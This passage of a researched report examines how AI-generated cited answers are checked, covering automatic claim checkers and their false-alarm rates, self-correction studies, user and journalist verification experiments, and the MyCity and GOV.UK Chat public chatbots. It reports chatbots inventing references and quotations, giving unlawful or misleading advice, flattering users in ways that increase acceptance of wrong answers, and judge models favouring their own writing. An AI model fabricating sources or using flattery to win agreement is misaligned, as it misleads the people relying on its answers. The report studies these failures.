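If 11% of claims are unsupported, the rate Xu and colleagues found in Google AI Overviews, about 70% of the checker's flags are right. If 1% are unsupported, only about 16% of the same checker's flags are right. In general, if a share *p* of claims is unsupported, and the checker catches a share *s* of these and clears a share *c* of the supported ones, the share of flags that are right is *sp* / (*sp* + (1 − *c*)(1 − *p*)).

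As the writing model improves, a growing share of the flags will be false alarms unless the checker improves too. Someone who investigates five flags and finds nothing wrong may stop reading them. The checker still saves a lot of work at the lower rate, because a person who investigates its 590 flags will find 95 of the 100 unsupported claims without reading the other 9,410 claims.

The checkers in the HalluMix table were less accurate than this. Their results imply that Microsoft's and Quotient's checkers cleared about 77% and 71% of supported texts. If they performed the same way on single claims, about three in ten of their flags would be right when 11% of the claims were unsupported, and about one in thirty when 1% were. These estimates are rough because many of the test's examples were whole passages.

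Errors in the earlier steps make the results worse still. Suppose the splitting step misses one claim in six, and the search fails to find the right passage for 5% of the supported claims, so the checker flags all of those. The judging step is still 95% accurate on both supported and unsupported claims. If 1,100 of 10,000 claims are unsupported, the whole process catches about 871 of them instead of 1,045. It also wrongly flags about 723 supported claims instead of 445, so the share of flags that are correct falls from 70% to about 55%. A vendor that reported only the accuracy of its judging step would not reveal this loss.

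False alarms also distort estimates of how often a system makes mistakes. In the 1% example, the checker flags 5.9% of claims, so treating the flagged share as the error rate would overstate it almost sixfold. An auditor who knows the checker's accuracy can correct for this. If *f* is the flagged share, the true rate is (*f* + *c* − 1) / (*s* + *c* − 1), which here gives 0.009 / 0.9, or 1%.

The correction becomes unreliable when errors are very rare. If a company wanted to show that fewer than 1 claim in 100,000 was wrong, the same checker would raise about 5,000 false alarms for every real error. Even a tiny change in its false alarm rate would then be larger than the error rate the company was trying to measure, so people would have to review the flagged claims.

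### Can a model correct itself?

*Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet* (Huang, Chen and colleagues, 2023) found that the models of the time struggled to correct their reasoning without outside feedback, using only their existing abilities, and sometimes did worse after trying. The paper calls this intrinsic self-correction. A developer relies on it when asking a model to review its own answer without the sources.

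A model's accuracy can fall when it reviews its answers, even if it is more likely to correct a wrong answer than to spoil a right one. Suppose 80% of its first answers are right. On review, it corrects 30% of the wrong ones but changes 10% of the right ones to wrong ones. It gains six percentage points and loses eight, so its accuracy falls to 78%.

Later research has not settled the question. The title of *Large Language Models have Intrinsic Self-Correction Ability* (2024) states the opposite conclusion, while *Self-Correction Bench* (2025) refers to a "self-correction blind spot". Companies have also introduced reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering and often return to earlier steps. The 2023 result is not a reliable guide to what these models can do on a mathematical problem, where careful rereading can expose a mistake.

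A model can't find out what a page says by thinking harder about its own answer, and even better models still make errors when they have the page. In PwC's test of research agents, pages cited by GPT-5.4 supported fewer than half of the claims attached to them. GPT-5.2 gave the right verdict on 62% of the drug answers when Blue Guardrails used it as the judge inside Ragas.

Models are much better at correcting their mistakes when something outside them reveals the errors. Models using Rao and colleagues' tool for testing web addresses removed nearly all their dead links, because the tool checks directly whether a link opens and the model only has to act on the result.

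OpenScholar (Asai, He and colleagues, 2024) answers scientific questions from published papers and reviews its drafts through a process called self-feedback. The model drafts an answer from the papers it has retrieved and writes comments on the draft. If a comment points to a gap, the system searches for more passages, and the model then revises the answer.

Suppose a draft on a drug's benefits omits its side effects. If the model flags the omission, the next search can find a trial that the first one missed. The loop can therefore repair some retrieval failures, which comparing the draft with its original sources cannot do. But the same model has to detect the gap, and if it doesn't identify side effects as relevant, it won't trigger the search.

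### The case for using a checker anyway

Checking whether a source supports a claim should be easier than writing an answer. The writer has to choose among many passages, combine them and decide what to leave out, whereas the checker compares one claim with one text. The MiniCheck result supports this, since a model far smaller than those that write answers matched GPT-4 at the comparison. The checker that Xu and colleagues used also agreed with people on nearly all the sampled verdicts.

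Comparing a claim with its sources is not always simple. A claim that a drug "usually works" may depend on five trials with different patients, and a reader would have to weigh all five to decide whether they support it. DeepTRACE's judge agreed only moderately with people. Checkers are most useful for names, dates, amounts and direct statements, which a person can also confirm quickly once a checker flags them.

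A second model may also detect errors that the first one missed. If each checker misses 20% of unsupported claims, and their errors are independent, only 4% of those claims will get past both. But models are often trained on similar text and may misinterpret the same ambiguous sentence. If the second checker misses 60% of the claims that the first one missed, 12% will get past both.

The extra checker also adds false alarms if the product flags a claim whenever either checker does. If each checker wrongly flags 5% of supported claims, the combined rate can rise to almost 10%. Flagging only the claims that both checkers flag reduces false alarms but misses more errors.

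Judging answers with models from different companies, as FACTS Grounding did, may reduce shared errors and a judge's preference for its own writing. Feng and colleagues found that GPT-5.5 strongly favored its own writing when it judged medical answers. To find out whether two models make different errors, a developer has to compare both models' verdicts with human verdicts on the same claims. Two models that agree may both be right, or they may both have misread the text in the same way.

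### Which of the four questions a checker can answer

An automatic checker can help answer one of the verifier's four questions, whether the source supports the claim. Its verdict applies only to the text it received, and a person still has to investigate doubtful cases and the most important claims.

A program that checks an answer against its source text cannot determine from that text whether the source is reliable, so even a perfect checker would have approved the answers that repeated Thomas Germain's hot dog ranking. A separate program could rate the website or look for signs that someone had copied the page, but it would need evidence from outside the page.

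A checking program also cannot find missing evidence by comparing an answer with the documents already retrieved. In the case of the two defendants, the system had discarded the record of the longer sentence before any checker could read it. A new search might recover the record, as OpenScholar's loop is meant to do, but evidence may exist even if the search doesn't find it.

Whether the answer is correct depends on both of these and on the reasoning that connects the claims. Google's button came closer to checking correctness than Microsoft's service does, because it searched for other pages that might contradict the answer. But it still compared text with text, which will not expose a false statement when no page contradicts it or when several pages have copied it.

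## How readers and journalists check cited answers

Automatic checkers leave doubtful cases and the most important claims to people, often ordinary readers looking at an answer with a few links. Experiments since 2024 have found that links make people trust an answer more, that people seldom use them, and that those who do look further still accept many wrong answers.

### How references affect trust

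The largest experiment, reported in *Human Trust in AI Search* (Li and Aral, 2025), involved 4,927 American adults in March and April 2024. Each participant read answers to the same nine queries, on subjects such as gun control, inflation and adult vaccines. The text came from Google's AI Overviews, then an experimental feature. The researchers kept each answer's wording the same and changed only how they presented it.

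The researchers showed one group the plain text and told them that AI had written it. They showed another group the same text formatted as an ordinary Google result and told them that AI had not written it. The other four groups saw the AI answer with an addition, such as clickable references. Participants rated each answer from 1 to 7 on five qualities, including accuracy and completeness, and the researchers averaged these ratings into a trust score. Participants also rated how willing they were to share the answer with a friend.

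| Difference from the plain AI answer | Trust | Willingness to share |
|---|---|---|
| Same text presented as an ordinary search result | +0.04 | +0.14 |
| Reference links | +0.09 | +0.12 |
| Colours showing how certain each statement is | −0.16 | −0.18 |
| Share of users who found such answers helpful | +0.02 | +0.02 |
| Explanation of how AI search works | −0.01 | +0.01 |

References increased trust, but by less than a tenth of a point on a seven-point scale. The evidence that people trust AI search less than ordinary search is even weaker. The main analysis treated all 44,343 ratings as separate observations, although each person gave nine. Li and Aral also randomly reassigned participants to the groups 500 times to see how often chance alone would produce differences as large as those they found. This happened 27% of the time for the difference in trust between AI and ordinary search,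 and 3% of the time for the effect of references. The test supported the finding that people are less willing to share AI answers.

To test whether reference quality mattered, the researchers made a second version of seven answers, replacing one reference in each with a broken link (five answers) or an irrelevant page (two). Participants trusted these versions only 0.02 points less, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

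One bad reference among several did little to reduce trust, but most participants probably never opened it, so this result doesn't show that people would accept a source they had seen to be bad. Participants with references clicked only 0.33 more times per answer than those without. If all the extra clicks were on links, they opened about one link for every three answers.

Google's original answers to the other two queries already contained errors. The answer about fighting inflation recommended higher government spending and lower taxes, which are remedies for deflation, and cited an article called "7 Ways Governments Fight Deflation". References still increased trust in this answer. This query was one of only three for which the increase was statistically significant.

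#### Irrelevant citations

In *Citations and Trust in LLM Generated Responses*, Ding, Facciani and colleagues let 303 participants ask ten questions of their own. ChatGPT answered in up to three sentences, with zero, one or five citations. Depending on the participant, the citations were either the top Google results for the answer or pages chosen at random from those found for earlier participants' questions. With random citations, an answer about the distance to the Moon might cite a page about cooking.

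Participants in this study trusted answers more when they had citations, but five citations had no more effect than one. Random citations increased trust less than relevant ones. Participants could see a page's address by hovering over the citation number, and every citation in the random group was likely to be irrelevant, whereas Li and Aral's participants had to find a single bad link among good ones. People may therefore notice poor citations when the signs are easy to see.

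Moving the mouse over a citation took little effort, but participants did so in only 193 of the 1,976 answers that had citations (9.8%), and only 42% of participants did so at least once. Ding and colleagues call this checking, but seeing a web address is a much weaker check than reading the page.

Participants gave lower trust ratings to the answers they checked. The researchers interpret checking as a sign of distrust, but checking could also have lowered trust, since someone who saw an unsuitable web address might trust the answer less. The experiment did not assign people to check answers, so it can't distinguish between the two explanations.

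### Checking depends more on the person than on the answer

In *The Decision to Verify*, Yazan, Situmeang and Verberne (2026) measured whether people end up with the right answer, which trust ratings don't show. Their 199 participants answered six multiple-choice questions with a chatbot available. The chatbot, based on GPT-4.1, gave a wrong answer to three of the six. One question was which animals other than primates were the first to recognise themselves in a mirror. The chatbot answered Asian elephants, but the right answer was bottlenose dolphins.

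Participants could use any other source, and a button opened a Google search for the question. They also installed a browser extension that recorded the pages they visited. Earlier experiments relied on participants reporting afterwards whether they had checked, which is less reliable.

Participants could search the whole web but still often accepted the chatbot's wrong answers. The study's statistical model implies that, on a typical question, they chose the right answer about 70% of the time when the chatbot was right and 23% when it was wrong, compared with 25% for guessing among the four options. The model also implies that they agreed with about 44% of the wrong answers (overreliance) and rejected about 30% of the right ones (underreliance).

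Participants were no more likely to visit an ordinary website when the chatbot was wrong than when it was right. Of the 199 participants, 82 visited such websites for all six questions and 63 for none. In a written comment afterwards, 115 said they checked only under certain conditions, but only 54 participants had visited websites for some questions and not others. Some of the others who said this may have varied their use of the chatbot or of other AI tools.

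People who trusted chatbots more were much less likely to visit websites. Yazan and colleagues describe this as an effect of prior trust, but they measured trust after the six questions, so participants who had checked and found the chatbot wrong may have reported less trust as a result. The strongest predictor of agreement was how difficult participants thought each question was for the chatbot. This has the same problem, because participants rated the difficulty after answering.

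When the chatbot was wrong, participants who felt they knew the subject were less accurate than others. Participants who knew more AI terms, such as "hallucination" and "token", were more accurate, although they didn't check more often. They may have been better at judging what they read.

#### A friendly chatbot

Half of the participants used a chatbot that opened with "Amazing question!" and used emojis and emotional language, but gave the same facts as the other chatbot. The friendly style roughly doubled the odds that a participant would agree with a wrong answer, enough to raise a 44% chance of agreement to about 62%. Because the researchers assigned the two styles at random, this result is better evidence of cause and effect than the results on trust. However, the friendly style did not significantly reduce accuracy, and only seven participants mentioned it in their comments.

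#### Why other AI tools seemed to help and web search did not

Participants who consulted other AI tools, including Google's AI summaries, were more accurate, but those who visited a greater number of ordinary websites were not. Yazan and colleagues suggest that checking with another AI tool may be useful because these tools can combine many sources quickly.

Their more detailed results give reasons to doubt this. People who generally used more AI tools were more accurate, but they did no better on the questions for which they used more AI than usual. If a second AI tool were correcting their answers, they should have done better on those questions. People who consult several tools may instead be more accurate for other reasons.

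The benefit was also statistically significant only when the chatbot's answer was correct. A second tool that agrees with a correct answer may persuade a doubtful user to keep it, but users need help most when the answer is wrong. In those cases, the study found no clear benefit from either AI tools or websites.

The choice of questions also put web search at a disadvantage. The researchers looked for questions on which sources conflicted and took the wrong options from misleading search results. The claim that elephants were the first non-primates to recognise themselves appears on many websites, so a participant who searched could easily find apparent confirmation of it. Searches on ordinary factual questions may return clearer results.

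Earlier research also found that searching can mislead. Yazan and colleagues cite five experiments by Aslett, Sanderson and colleagues (2024) in which people who searched online about false or misleading news articles became 18–22% more likely to rate them as true. They also cite an experiment by Kim, Liao and colleagues (2024) in which people answered medical questions with an AI system and could search the web. Searching reduced blind agreement and improved accuracy, but people with the AI system still did worse than those without it.

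The sample may also differ from the general public. Many people left the survey when they learned they had to install a browser extension. The researchers removed participants who agreed with the chatbot on every question and finished in under five minutes. Some of these people may not have taken the survey seriously, but others may have relied completely on the chatbot, which was the behaviour under study.

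### What clicks show outside the laboratory

In ordinary use, people open the sources far less often. The Pew Research Center analysed the browsing of 900 American adults in March 2025 (*Google users are less likely to click on links when an AI summary appears in the results*, 2025). When a results page had an AI summary, they clicked a link in the summary on 1% of visits and an ordinary search result on 8%. When there was no summary, they clicked an ordinary result on 15% of visits.

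Participants in Yazan and colleagues' experiment visited at least one other page for more than 60% of the questions. They knew that a browser extension was recording their visits, the survey encouraged them to search, and the questions were hard. Laboratory experiments like this probably overestimate how often people check answers in daily life.

Pew's comparison does not prove that the summaries caused the fall in clicks, because Google shows summaries more often for some kinds of searches than for others. When Li and Aral ran 11,372 queries in seven countries in late 2024, 49% of those phrased as questions produced an AI Overview, compared with 4% of searches for a particular website. Someone looking for a particular website is almost certain to click, with or without a summary. A fair test would show or hide the summary at random for the same kinds of searches.

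A missing click shows that the reader did not open the source from that page, but not that they believed the answer. Someone trying to remember an actor's name may recognise it at once, and someone who doubts a summary may run another search or ask a doctor. Others may ignore the summary.

People who click on a source aren't necessarily checking the answer. They may open a recipe site because they want to cook the dish, or open a source and leave without finding the relevant passage. In Li and Aral's experiment, people who trusted an answer more clicked slightly more on the page, whereas Ding and colleagues found that people had less trust in the answers they checked. Click counts alone therefore can't measure trust or distrust.

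Pew's 1% is still useful as an upper limit. Even if every click on a summary's links was an attempt to check it, readers made that attempt on only 1% of visits. A company that presents links as its main protection against errors is relying on something readers rarely use.

### Journalists as reviewers

Journalists have more practice judging sources, and several news organisations have asked them to grade AI answers. In the largest such review, *News Integrity in AI Assistants* (2025), the European Broadcasting Union (EBU) and the BBC collected about 3,000 answers about the news from the free versions of ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity in May and June 2025. Journalists from 22 public broadcasters in 18 countries graded them.

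The journalists judged each answer's accuracy, sourcing and context, whether it separated fact from opinion, and whether it added opinions that the source did not express. They found at least one significant issue in 45% of answers. The most common problem was sourcing, with missing, misleading or incorrect attributions in 31% of answers. About 20% had major accuracy problems.

The results differed widely between products. Gemini had significant issues in 76% of its answers, mostly because of its sourcing. The other three assistants averaged about 35%, assuming each assistant contributed the same number of answers. All four products have changed since then.

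The 45% can't be compared with the per-claim rates in the audits of Google AI Overviews, because it is a share of whole answers, and an answer could fail on any of five criteria. An answer with accurate facts and working links could still fail for leaving out context that a journalist considered essential.

The reviewers' judgments are partly subjective. Two editors may agree that an answer omits something but disagree about whether it matters, and reviewers in 18 countries may apply different standards. The reviewers also knew that AI had written the answers. News organisations compete with these products for readers, so their staff may be less forgiving than neutral reviewers, but they are also well placed to notice when an answer misrepresents their own reporting.

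The EBU and BBC review had no human baseline, which would have required journalists to answer the same questions under the same conditions and others to grade the results blind. Vals AI's test of legal research tools included one. Without it, the review's figures show how often the assistants fell short of journalists' standards, but not whether a person answering as quickly would have done better.

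In a similar review that the BBC carried out on its own in December 2024, 51% of answers had significant issues. In the BBC's part of the 2025 review, 37% did. This suggests that the assistants improved, but the two reviews used different questions, which may explain some of the change.

#### The Tow Center's test

Jaźwińska and Chandrasekar tested eight AI search tools for Columbia University's Tow Center for Digital Journalism (*AI Search Has a Citation Problem*, 2025). They gave the tools passages from news articles and asked for each article's headline, publisher, date and web address. The tools answered more than 60% of the 1,600 queries incorrectly. Error rates ranged from 37% for Perplexity to 94% for Grok 3.

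The researchers had chosen passages for which an ordinary Google search returned the original article among its first three results, so AI search tools that failed to identify the article had a real weakness. But few people use AI search to trace a quotation, and a tool that fails at this may still summarise an article accurately.

### How researchers check answers in their own work

The journalists in these reviews were told to look for mistakes. Visani Scozzi, Makri and Madhyastha (2026), in *Although Powerful, it's not Infallible*, observed 16 academic researchers who had not been told to do so. They used the AI tools of their choice, most often ChatGPT, for a task they had already planned, and talked through what they were doing. They learned only afterwards that the study was about checking.

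Nine of the 16 participants said they did not trust language models, but they still didn't check everything. Several postponed checking until they needed the information for a paper or thesis. By then, a researcher may already have used an unchecked claim to decide what to read next. Lawyers can also put off checking when they draft, but a court can punish them if they never do it.

People often decided whether to check an answer by weighing the effort against what they expected to gain. Six participants noticed inaccuracies and accepted them. One saw that ChatGPT had confused two versions of GPT-4 in a summary of a paper, but considered the difference unimportant. The same person checked where the paper's data came from because the task depended on it. This is a sensible way to use limited time if the person judges correctly which details matter.

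Participants became suspicious when an answer conflicted with what they knew, but a familiar name could reassure them. One participant accepted a suggestion to use the concept of intersectionality, which she already knew, and left further reading for later. Participants often accepted summaries of unfamiliar papers without checking them, because they thought the tools were good at summarising and that checking was not worth the effort.

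A successful check could also discourage later ones. One participant, who had received false quotations from AI, checked a quotation and found its two parts in separate sentences of the same paragraph. The participant considered the quotation correct and did not check the next two.

#### Why checks failed

Some participants checked answers and still did not get a reliable result. Visani Scozzi and colleagues describe an "illusion of relevance", in which an answer repeats the words of the question and lists sources with suitable titles. One researcher wanted papers about storytelling in participatory design (design work that involves future users) for health conditions, and used the word "narratives" in the first request. The first answer mentioned storytelling in its opening paragraph, but the papers it listed were about other topics. The researcher noticed only when a later answer also seemed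 wrong, and then had to read back through the conversation to find where the problem had started.

Searching a source for the words in an answer can also fail, because the model may have rephrased the source. One participant searched a paper for "mind perception theory" and found nothing, then removed the last word and found the passage. Others gave up or could not remember the exact wording. The tools only occasionally showed where in a document a claim came from, for example with a page number.

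Participants also commonly asked the same tool for better sources. One who was working on a new subject asked three times for references and received invented ones in a convincing academic format, along with the same two links each time. Another rejected a possibly useful paper because the research tool Consensus had wrongly labeled it a systematic review. Nothing in the final work would have revealed the error.

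None of the participants who used Gemini tried its double-check button, which Google still offered at the time. The study had sixteen participants, too few to show how common these habits are among researchers. It is more useful for explaining how someone who knows the risks can still accept a wrong answer.

### Interfaces that make checking easier

A good interface would help people reject more wrong answers without rejecting more right ones. In Yazan and colleagues' experiment, people agreed with an estimated 70% of right answers and 44% of wrong ones, according to the model, a gap of 26 percentage points. An effective aid would widen this gap, whereas raising or lowering trust in every answer would leave it much the same. Most studies of interface aids have measured trust and behaviour rather than this gap.

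#### Links and coloured warnings

Li and Aral found that ordinary reference links increased the time people spent on each answer by about six seconds. The links also increased trust, but by roughly the same amount whether or not one of the references was bad, so there is no sign that they helped people tell good answers from bad ones.

Colours that showed certainty had the opposite effect on both trust and time spent. In the highlighting group, green marked statements with valid references, and orange marked statements for which the researchers had found conflicting evidence online. The explanations of the colours used the same wording as Gemini's double-check button. People trusted these answers less and spent about five seconds less on each, so the warnings don't seem to have made them investigate.

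Some answers in this group had both colours and others had only orange, and trust was 0.34 points lower for those with only orange. Li and Aral conclude that both versions reduce trust. However, if about half of the answers had only orange, their averages imply that the version with both colours left trust almost unchanged. Most of the fall would then come from showing warnings without marking which statements were well supported.

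#### Exact quotations that open at the right passage

Another approach makes the evidence easier to find. *Glanceable Verification Indicators for AI-Assisted Storytelling* (Xu, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) tested it with 26 film-makers, journalists and other creative professionals. Each used an AI assistant to develop story ideas about climate change from 162 documents. In both versions tested, the answers contained quotations with numbered citations that opened the source document.

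In the enhanced version, a program also compared each quotation with the source. It underlined the quotation in green for a close match, yellow for a partial match and red for a weak one. Clicking the quotation opened the document at that passage, which spared the user the searching that had caused the academic researchers so much trouble.

| Average per participant | Ordinary version | With coloured, clickable quotations |
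|---|---|---|
| Times the mouse moved over a citation or underlined quotation | 3.5 | 21.4 |
| Source documents opened | 1.8 | 2.6 |
| Source views under 30 seconds | 0.4 | 1.3 |
| Trust (1 to 7) | 4.6 | 5.1 |
| Ease of checking (1 to 7) | 5.2 | 5.4 |

The sixfold increase in mouse movements is less impressive than it looks because almost 95% of the movements in the enhanced version were over coloured quotations. These were plain text in the ordinary version, so movements over them could not be counted there. Movements over the numbered citations fell to about one per person. The increase in documents opened and the small difference in how easy people found checking could both be due to chance. The increase in short visits was statistically significant, as one would expect if people could go directly to the passage.

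The colours directed attention to the right places. Participants moved the mouse over each yellow or red quotation about four times as often as over each green one. The researchers reviewed all 84 yellow and red quotations by hand and confirmed that 79 were wrong. The model had invented 37 of them, attributed 36 to the wrong source and paraphrased the other six. By this measure, 94% of the warnings were right, a far higher share than for most of the automatic checkers described earlier.

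Matching words is easier than judging support, which helps explain the high figure. The researchers did not report a similar review of the 1,256 green quotations, so it is unclear how many errors the program missed. A green line also shows only that the words appear in the document, and an exact quotation may not fully support the claim attached to it, as in Zhang and colleagues' test of medical answers.

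The study did not measure whether participants kept fewer false quotations in their work. Their higher trust would be justified if they relied on green quotations and rejected red ones, but it could also mean the colours made the whole answer look more reliable. Several participants said they had too little time to check further, even though each had 20 minutes for the task.

#### Explanations instead of sources

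An assistant can also save readers time by explaining whether a claim is true. In *Large Language Models Help Humans Verify Truthfulness* (Si, Goyal and colleagues, 2024, cited by Yazan and colleagues), people checked claims with either ChatGPT's explanations or passages from Wikipedia. Those with the explanations were faster and about as accurate overall, but they did worse when the explanation was wrong. A passage from the source takes longer to read, but it gives the reader evidence other than the model's own account.

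## Oversight of public answer services

People seldom open the sources behind an AI answer, so an organisation that offers such answers to the public has to do most of the checking itself. New York City and the British government built chatbots to answer questions using their official web pages. New York kept its chatbot online after reporters found serious errors, and a new mayor later decided to close it. Britain tested its chatbot for more than two years before general release, but some of its answers were still misleading.

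### MyCity in New York

New York City launched the MyCity chatbot in October 2023 as a "one-stop shop" for business owners, according to Brooklyn Eagle's *NYC's AI chatbot was caught telling businesses to break the law* (2024). The chatbot ran on Microsoft's AI service. THE CITY (2024) reported that a press release promised "trusted information from more than 2,000 NYC Business web pages".

In March 2024, the investigative news outlet The Markup tested New York City's AI chatbot. Its report, *NYC's AI Chatbot Tells Businesses to Break the Law* (2024), described answers that allowed employers to take workers' tips and landlords to turn away tenants because of their source of income. Engadget noted another wrong answer, about whether businesses must tell staff about scheduling changes. According to TechRadar's *A New York business chatbot is sending out some particularly bad information*, the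 chatbot also answered that a business could refuse cash, although the city had banned this in 2020.

Reporters chose the questions, so the investigation does not show how often the chatbot was wrong. But these were everyday questions for a business owner, and anyone who enforced the city's rules on tips or housing could have asked them before the launch.

A spokesperson for the city's technology office replied that the site already described the chatbot as a pilot and told users to double-check its responses. Eric Adams, then the mayor, admitted that the answers were "wrong in some areas" but left the service running. He said it needed real-world use to improve, according to The Markup's *Malfunctioning NYC AI Chatbot Still Active* (2024).

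The city then strengthened the warning, telling users always to check the information against the links or the MyCity Business site and not to treat responses as legal or professional advice. Business owners who had come for trusted information now had to check the rules themselves. Julia Stoyanovich, a computer scientist at New York University, called the city's approach "reckless and irresponsible", according to NYU's *NYC’s AI chatbot was caught telling businesses to break the law*.

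The chatbot remained in place after Adams left office. The Markup's *Mamdani to kill the NYC AI chatbot* (2026) reported that in January 2026 his successor, Zohran Mamdani, called it "unusable" and said ending it would help close a budget gap.

### The GOV.UK Chat pilots

GOV.UK is the British government's main website. The Government Digital Service (GDS), which runs it, built the first prototype of GOV.UK Chat in July 2023 and tested it with the public three times before release.

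| | Late 2023 | From November 2024 | Autumn 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Where people used it | Private test by invitation | Selected business pages of the website | Test version of the GOV.UK app |
| People | 1,000 invited | 10,136 users | 641 users |
| Language model | GPT-3.5 Turbo | GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini | Claude Sonnet 4 |
| Survey responses | 157 | 576 | 45 |
| Answers reviewed | A sample | 1,084 | 1,338 |

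In the first pilot, nearly 70% of survey respondents found the answers useful, according to GDS's *The findings of our first generative AI experiment* (2024). However, experts who graded a sample concluded that the answers did not reach the accuracy GOV.UK requires. They also found a few hallucinations (incorrect information presented as fact), mostly in reply to ambiguous or inappropriate questions. Some users dismissed the risk of errors because they trusted the GOV.UK name.

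*We're running a private beta of GOV.UK Chat* (2024) describes several changes GDS made before the second pilot. Tax specialists at HM Revenue and Customs (HMRC) scored answers as the system developed, and GDS compared other answers with examples written by its content designers, the people who write and edit official guidance. GDS also added filters to decide which questions the chatbot should answer, and put "Check this answer" links under each reply.

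GDS also limited the chatbot's search to about 100,000 of GOV.UK's more than 700,000 pages by October 2025, according to *GOV.UK Chat*, an official record from the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology. GDS had removed types of document that were likely to contain personal data or were unsuitable for a chatbot. The first prototype processed whole pages, some of which were too long for the model. The later version split pages at their headings into about 700,000 passages.

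During the second pilot, some people received no answer because their question was unclear. GDS therefore had the chatbot ask a clarifying question in such cases, and it later answered 88% of in-scope questions.

#### What the 90% means

*5 things we learned testing GOV.UK Chat* (GDS, March 2026) reported that accuracy had risen from 76%, the earliest benchmark, to 90%. Subject experts and automatic tools graded the answers and counted one as accurate only if it met all the standards for published guidance, so many of the failures were incomplete answers rather than false ones.

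This test is stricter than most behind vendors' claims. However, GDS does not report how many answers each figure covers, or whether it used the same questions both times. If the 90% covers only the questions the chatbot answered, about 79% of in-scope questions (0.88 × 0.90) received an accurate answer.

That month, a minister told Parliament that GDS assessed the chatbot through user testing and "independent evaluation", according to Parallel Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026). The AI Security Institute, a separate government body, tested the chatbot's safety, but the experts GDS mentions as having graded its accuracy came from GDS and other departments.

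There is less evidence that the chatbot became more useful. GDS reports that 73% of app users in a follow-up survey found it useful. If that figure comes from the 45 survey responses in the last pilot, it represents 33 people, and the true share could be from about 59% to 84%, a range that includes the 2023 result. According to the DSIT record, users in the second pilot found the chatbot faster and easier than browsing GOV.UK, but only comparable to the site's search.

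### Release and the first reported errors

GDS opened the chatbot to all GOV.UK app users on 26 March 2026 without publicising it. More than 7,800 people had asked over 15,000 questions by the official launch on 14 May, according to GDS's *Answers in seconds, 24/7* (2026). If 10% of the answers fell short of the standard, that would be about 1,500 in seven weeks.

The government's publicity was less cautious than GDS's own statements. DSIT's *Millions to get faster, easier access to government support* promised "clear, reliable answers instantly", but GDS had measured an average wait of 10.7 seconds and said the chatbot could make mistakes. Ian Murray, then the minister for digital government, said the chatbot had been "tested to essentially destruction" and was "much more accurate than the human context". GDS's accounts of the pilots compare the chatbot with consumer AI assistants but give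 no accuracy figure for call-centre staff.

Dan Neidle, a tax expert testing the chatbot for The Times, asked whether a pay rise from £99,000 to £100,000 would affect his tax-free childcare. It replied that he would remain eligible because the scheme "does not have an upper income limit", according to LBC's *New government AI chatbot accused of offering 'misleading' tax advice*. In fact, a parent loses eligibility when their expected adjusted net income (income after certain deductions) exceeds £100,000.

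At exactly £100,000, he would still have qualified, so the conclusion could have been right even though the reason was false. But a parent who believed that reason might accept another small pay rise and lose the support. Public Sector Network's *The model is not the service*, an opinion paper by a consultancy, paraphrases the chatbot more mildly, as saying that no limit affected someone at that income. That would be true but would still omit the figure the parent needed.

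Neidle also asked about selling two MacBooks on eBay for £1,300. The chatbot answered that the tax depended on whether the profit was subject to capital gains tax, which does not apply to a MacBook. Both questions were about tax, his own field, so they are weak evidence of the overall error rate. They still show why an average is not enough, since the 90% figure counts a missing detail about a parking permit the same as a missing limit on childcare support.

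On 1 July, Cummings (2026) wrote in *GOV.UK app* that thousands of people were using GOV.UK Chat, and that GDS was exploring AI agents that could complete tasks for users. The 20 August 2026 version of the government page *Download the GOV.UK app* (2025) still listed the chatbot. GDS had planned to begin testing ways to offer it on the website later in the year.

### The tasks of oversight and who does them

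The two services suggest seven tasks for anyone who runs a public answer service. The table shows who is best placed to do each one and what GDS did.

| Task | Who should do it | GOV.UK Chat |
|---|---|---|
| Write test questions with model answers | Subject experts | Content designers wrote example answers, and HMRC experts scored the chatbot's |
| Decide whether to release | A senior official who did not build the system | GDS ran three internal phases before testing with outside users |
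| Log answers and review a sample | Trained reviewers with subject knowledge | GDS keeps logs for 12 months, and automatic monitoring sends possible problems to staff |
| Receive reports of errors | A support team that can pass them to experts | Users can send feedback from the app's menu |
| Keep each source page correct | The department that wrote the page | The search index updates whenever someone publishes or changes a page |
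| Retest after a change of model or corpus | Developers, with experts grading the answers that changed | GDS tests changes against six criteria |
| Switch the service off | A named official with authority to act at once | A director is the senior responsible owner |

Subject experts should write the test questions because they know which exceptions cause trouble. A developer might ask only how to apply for childcare, but an HMRC specialist would also think of the £100,000 limit. Some questions should stay hidden from the developers to show whether an improvement works beyond the cases that prompted it. In *Developing GOV.UK Chat* (2026), GDS says it cannot fix queries one by one because the service covers so many topics.

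Someone other than the developers should decide whether to release the service, because developers have an interest in launching it. *Evaluation-driven approach to building safe, fair and reliable AI*, a testing framework for British government teams, gives go/no-go decisions to senior responsible owners and governance boards. They need separate results for each important subject. For example, if a tenth of the test questions are about benefits and the service gets only 60% of those right, it can still reach 90% overall by scoring slightly over 93% on the rest.

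Once the service is running, reviewers need a random sample of logged answers as well as those flagged by automatic monitoring, because the monitoring may miss the same errors as the chatbot. The data kept must also be reliable. *Are IRS Chatbots Really Helping Taxpayers?* (Bramwell, 2026) reports that the US Treasury's inspector general for tax found the tax agency's chatbot data too unreliable to show whether the chatbots worked well.

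User reports can reveal errors that the sample missed, but they cannot measure how common errors are. Neidle recognised the wrong answers because he already knew the law. Most people ask a chatbot because they do not know the answer, so they have little reason to report a plausible mistake.

An operator needs someone responsible for each source page, as well as rules about which pages may enter the corpus. If a page explains who qualifies for childcare support in one section and gives the income limit in another, the search may return only the first section. The department that wrote the page can fix this by moving the limit next to the rule. On GOV.UK, that correction would reach the chatbot's index automatically. A new mistake would too, so the operator has to rerun the tests after important changes to the guidance.

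Changing the model requires the same care. GDS used language models from two companies across its three pilots, and it designed the system to accept newer ones. Suppose a service answers 450 of 500 test questions correctly, and a new model corrects 20 of the wrong answers but gets 20 of the others wrong. The score is still 90%, so reviewers would find the new errors only by comparing the two models' answers question by question.

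Officials with the power to switch off a service can also switch off only part of it. GOV.UK Chat does not offer translation because the government cannot yet guarantee accurate translations, according to Which?'s *Government launches AI chatbot*. New York could have blocked questions about employment and housing law while it investigated the errors. It is best to decide in advance what will trigger a shutdown, because an official who has just promoted a service has reasons to give it more time.

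### Moffatt v. Air Canada and the customer's duty to check

Both governments told users to verify the answers. The "human review" entry in the DSIT record describes only the user, who can see the source pages and is encouraged to check them. In 2024, a Canadian tribunal considered how much of this checking an organisation can leave to the public.

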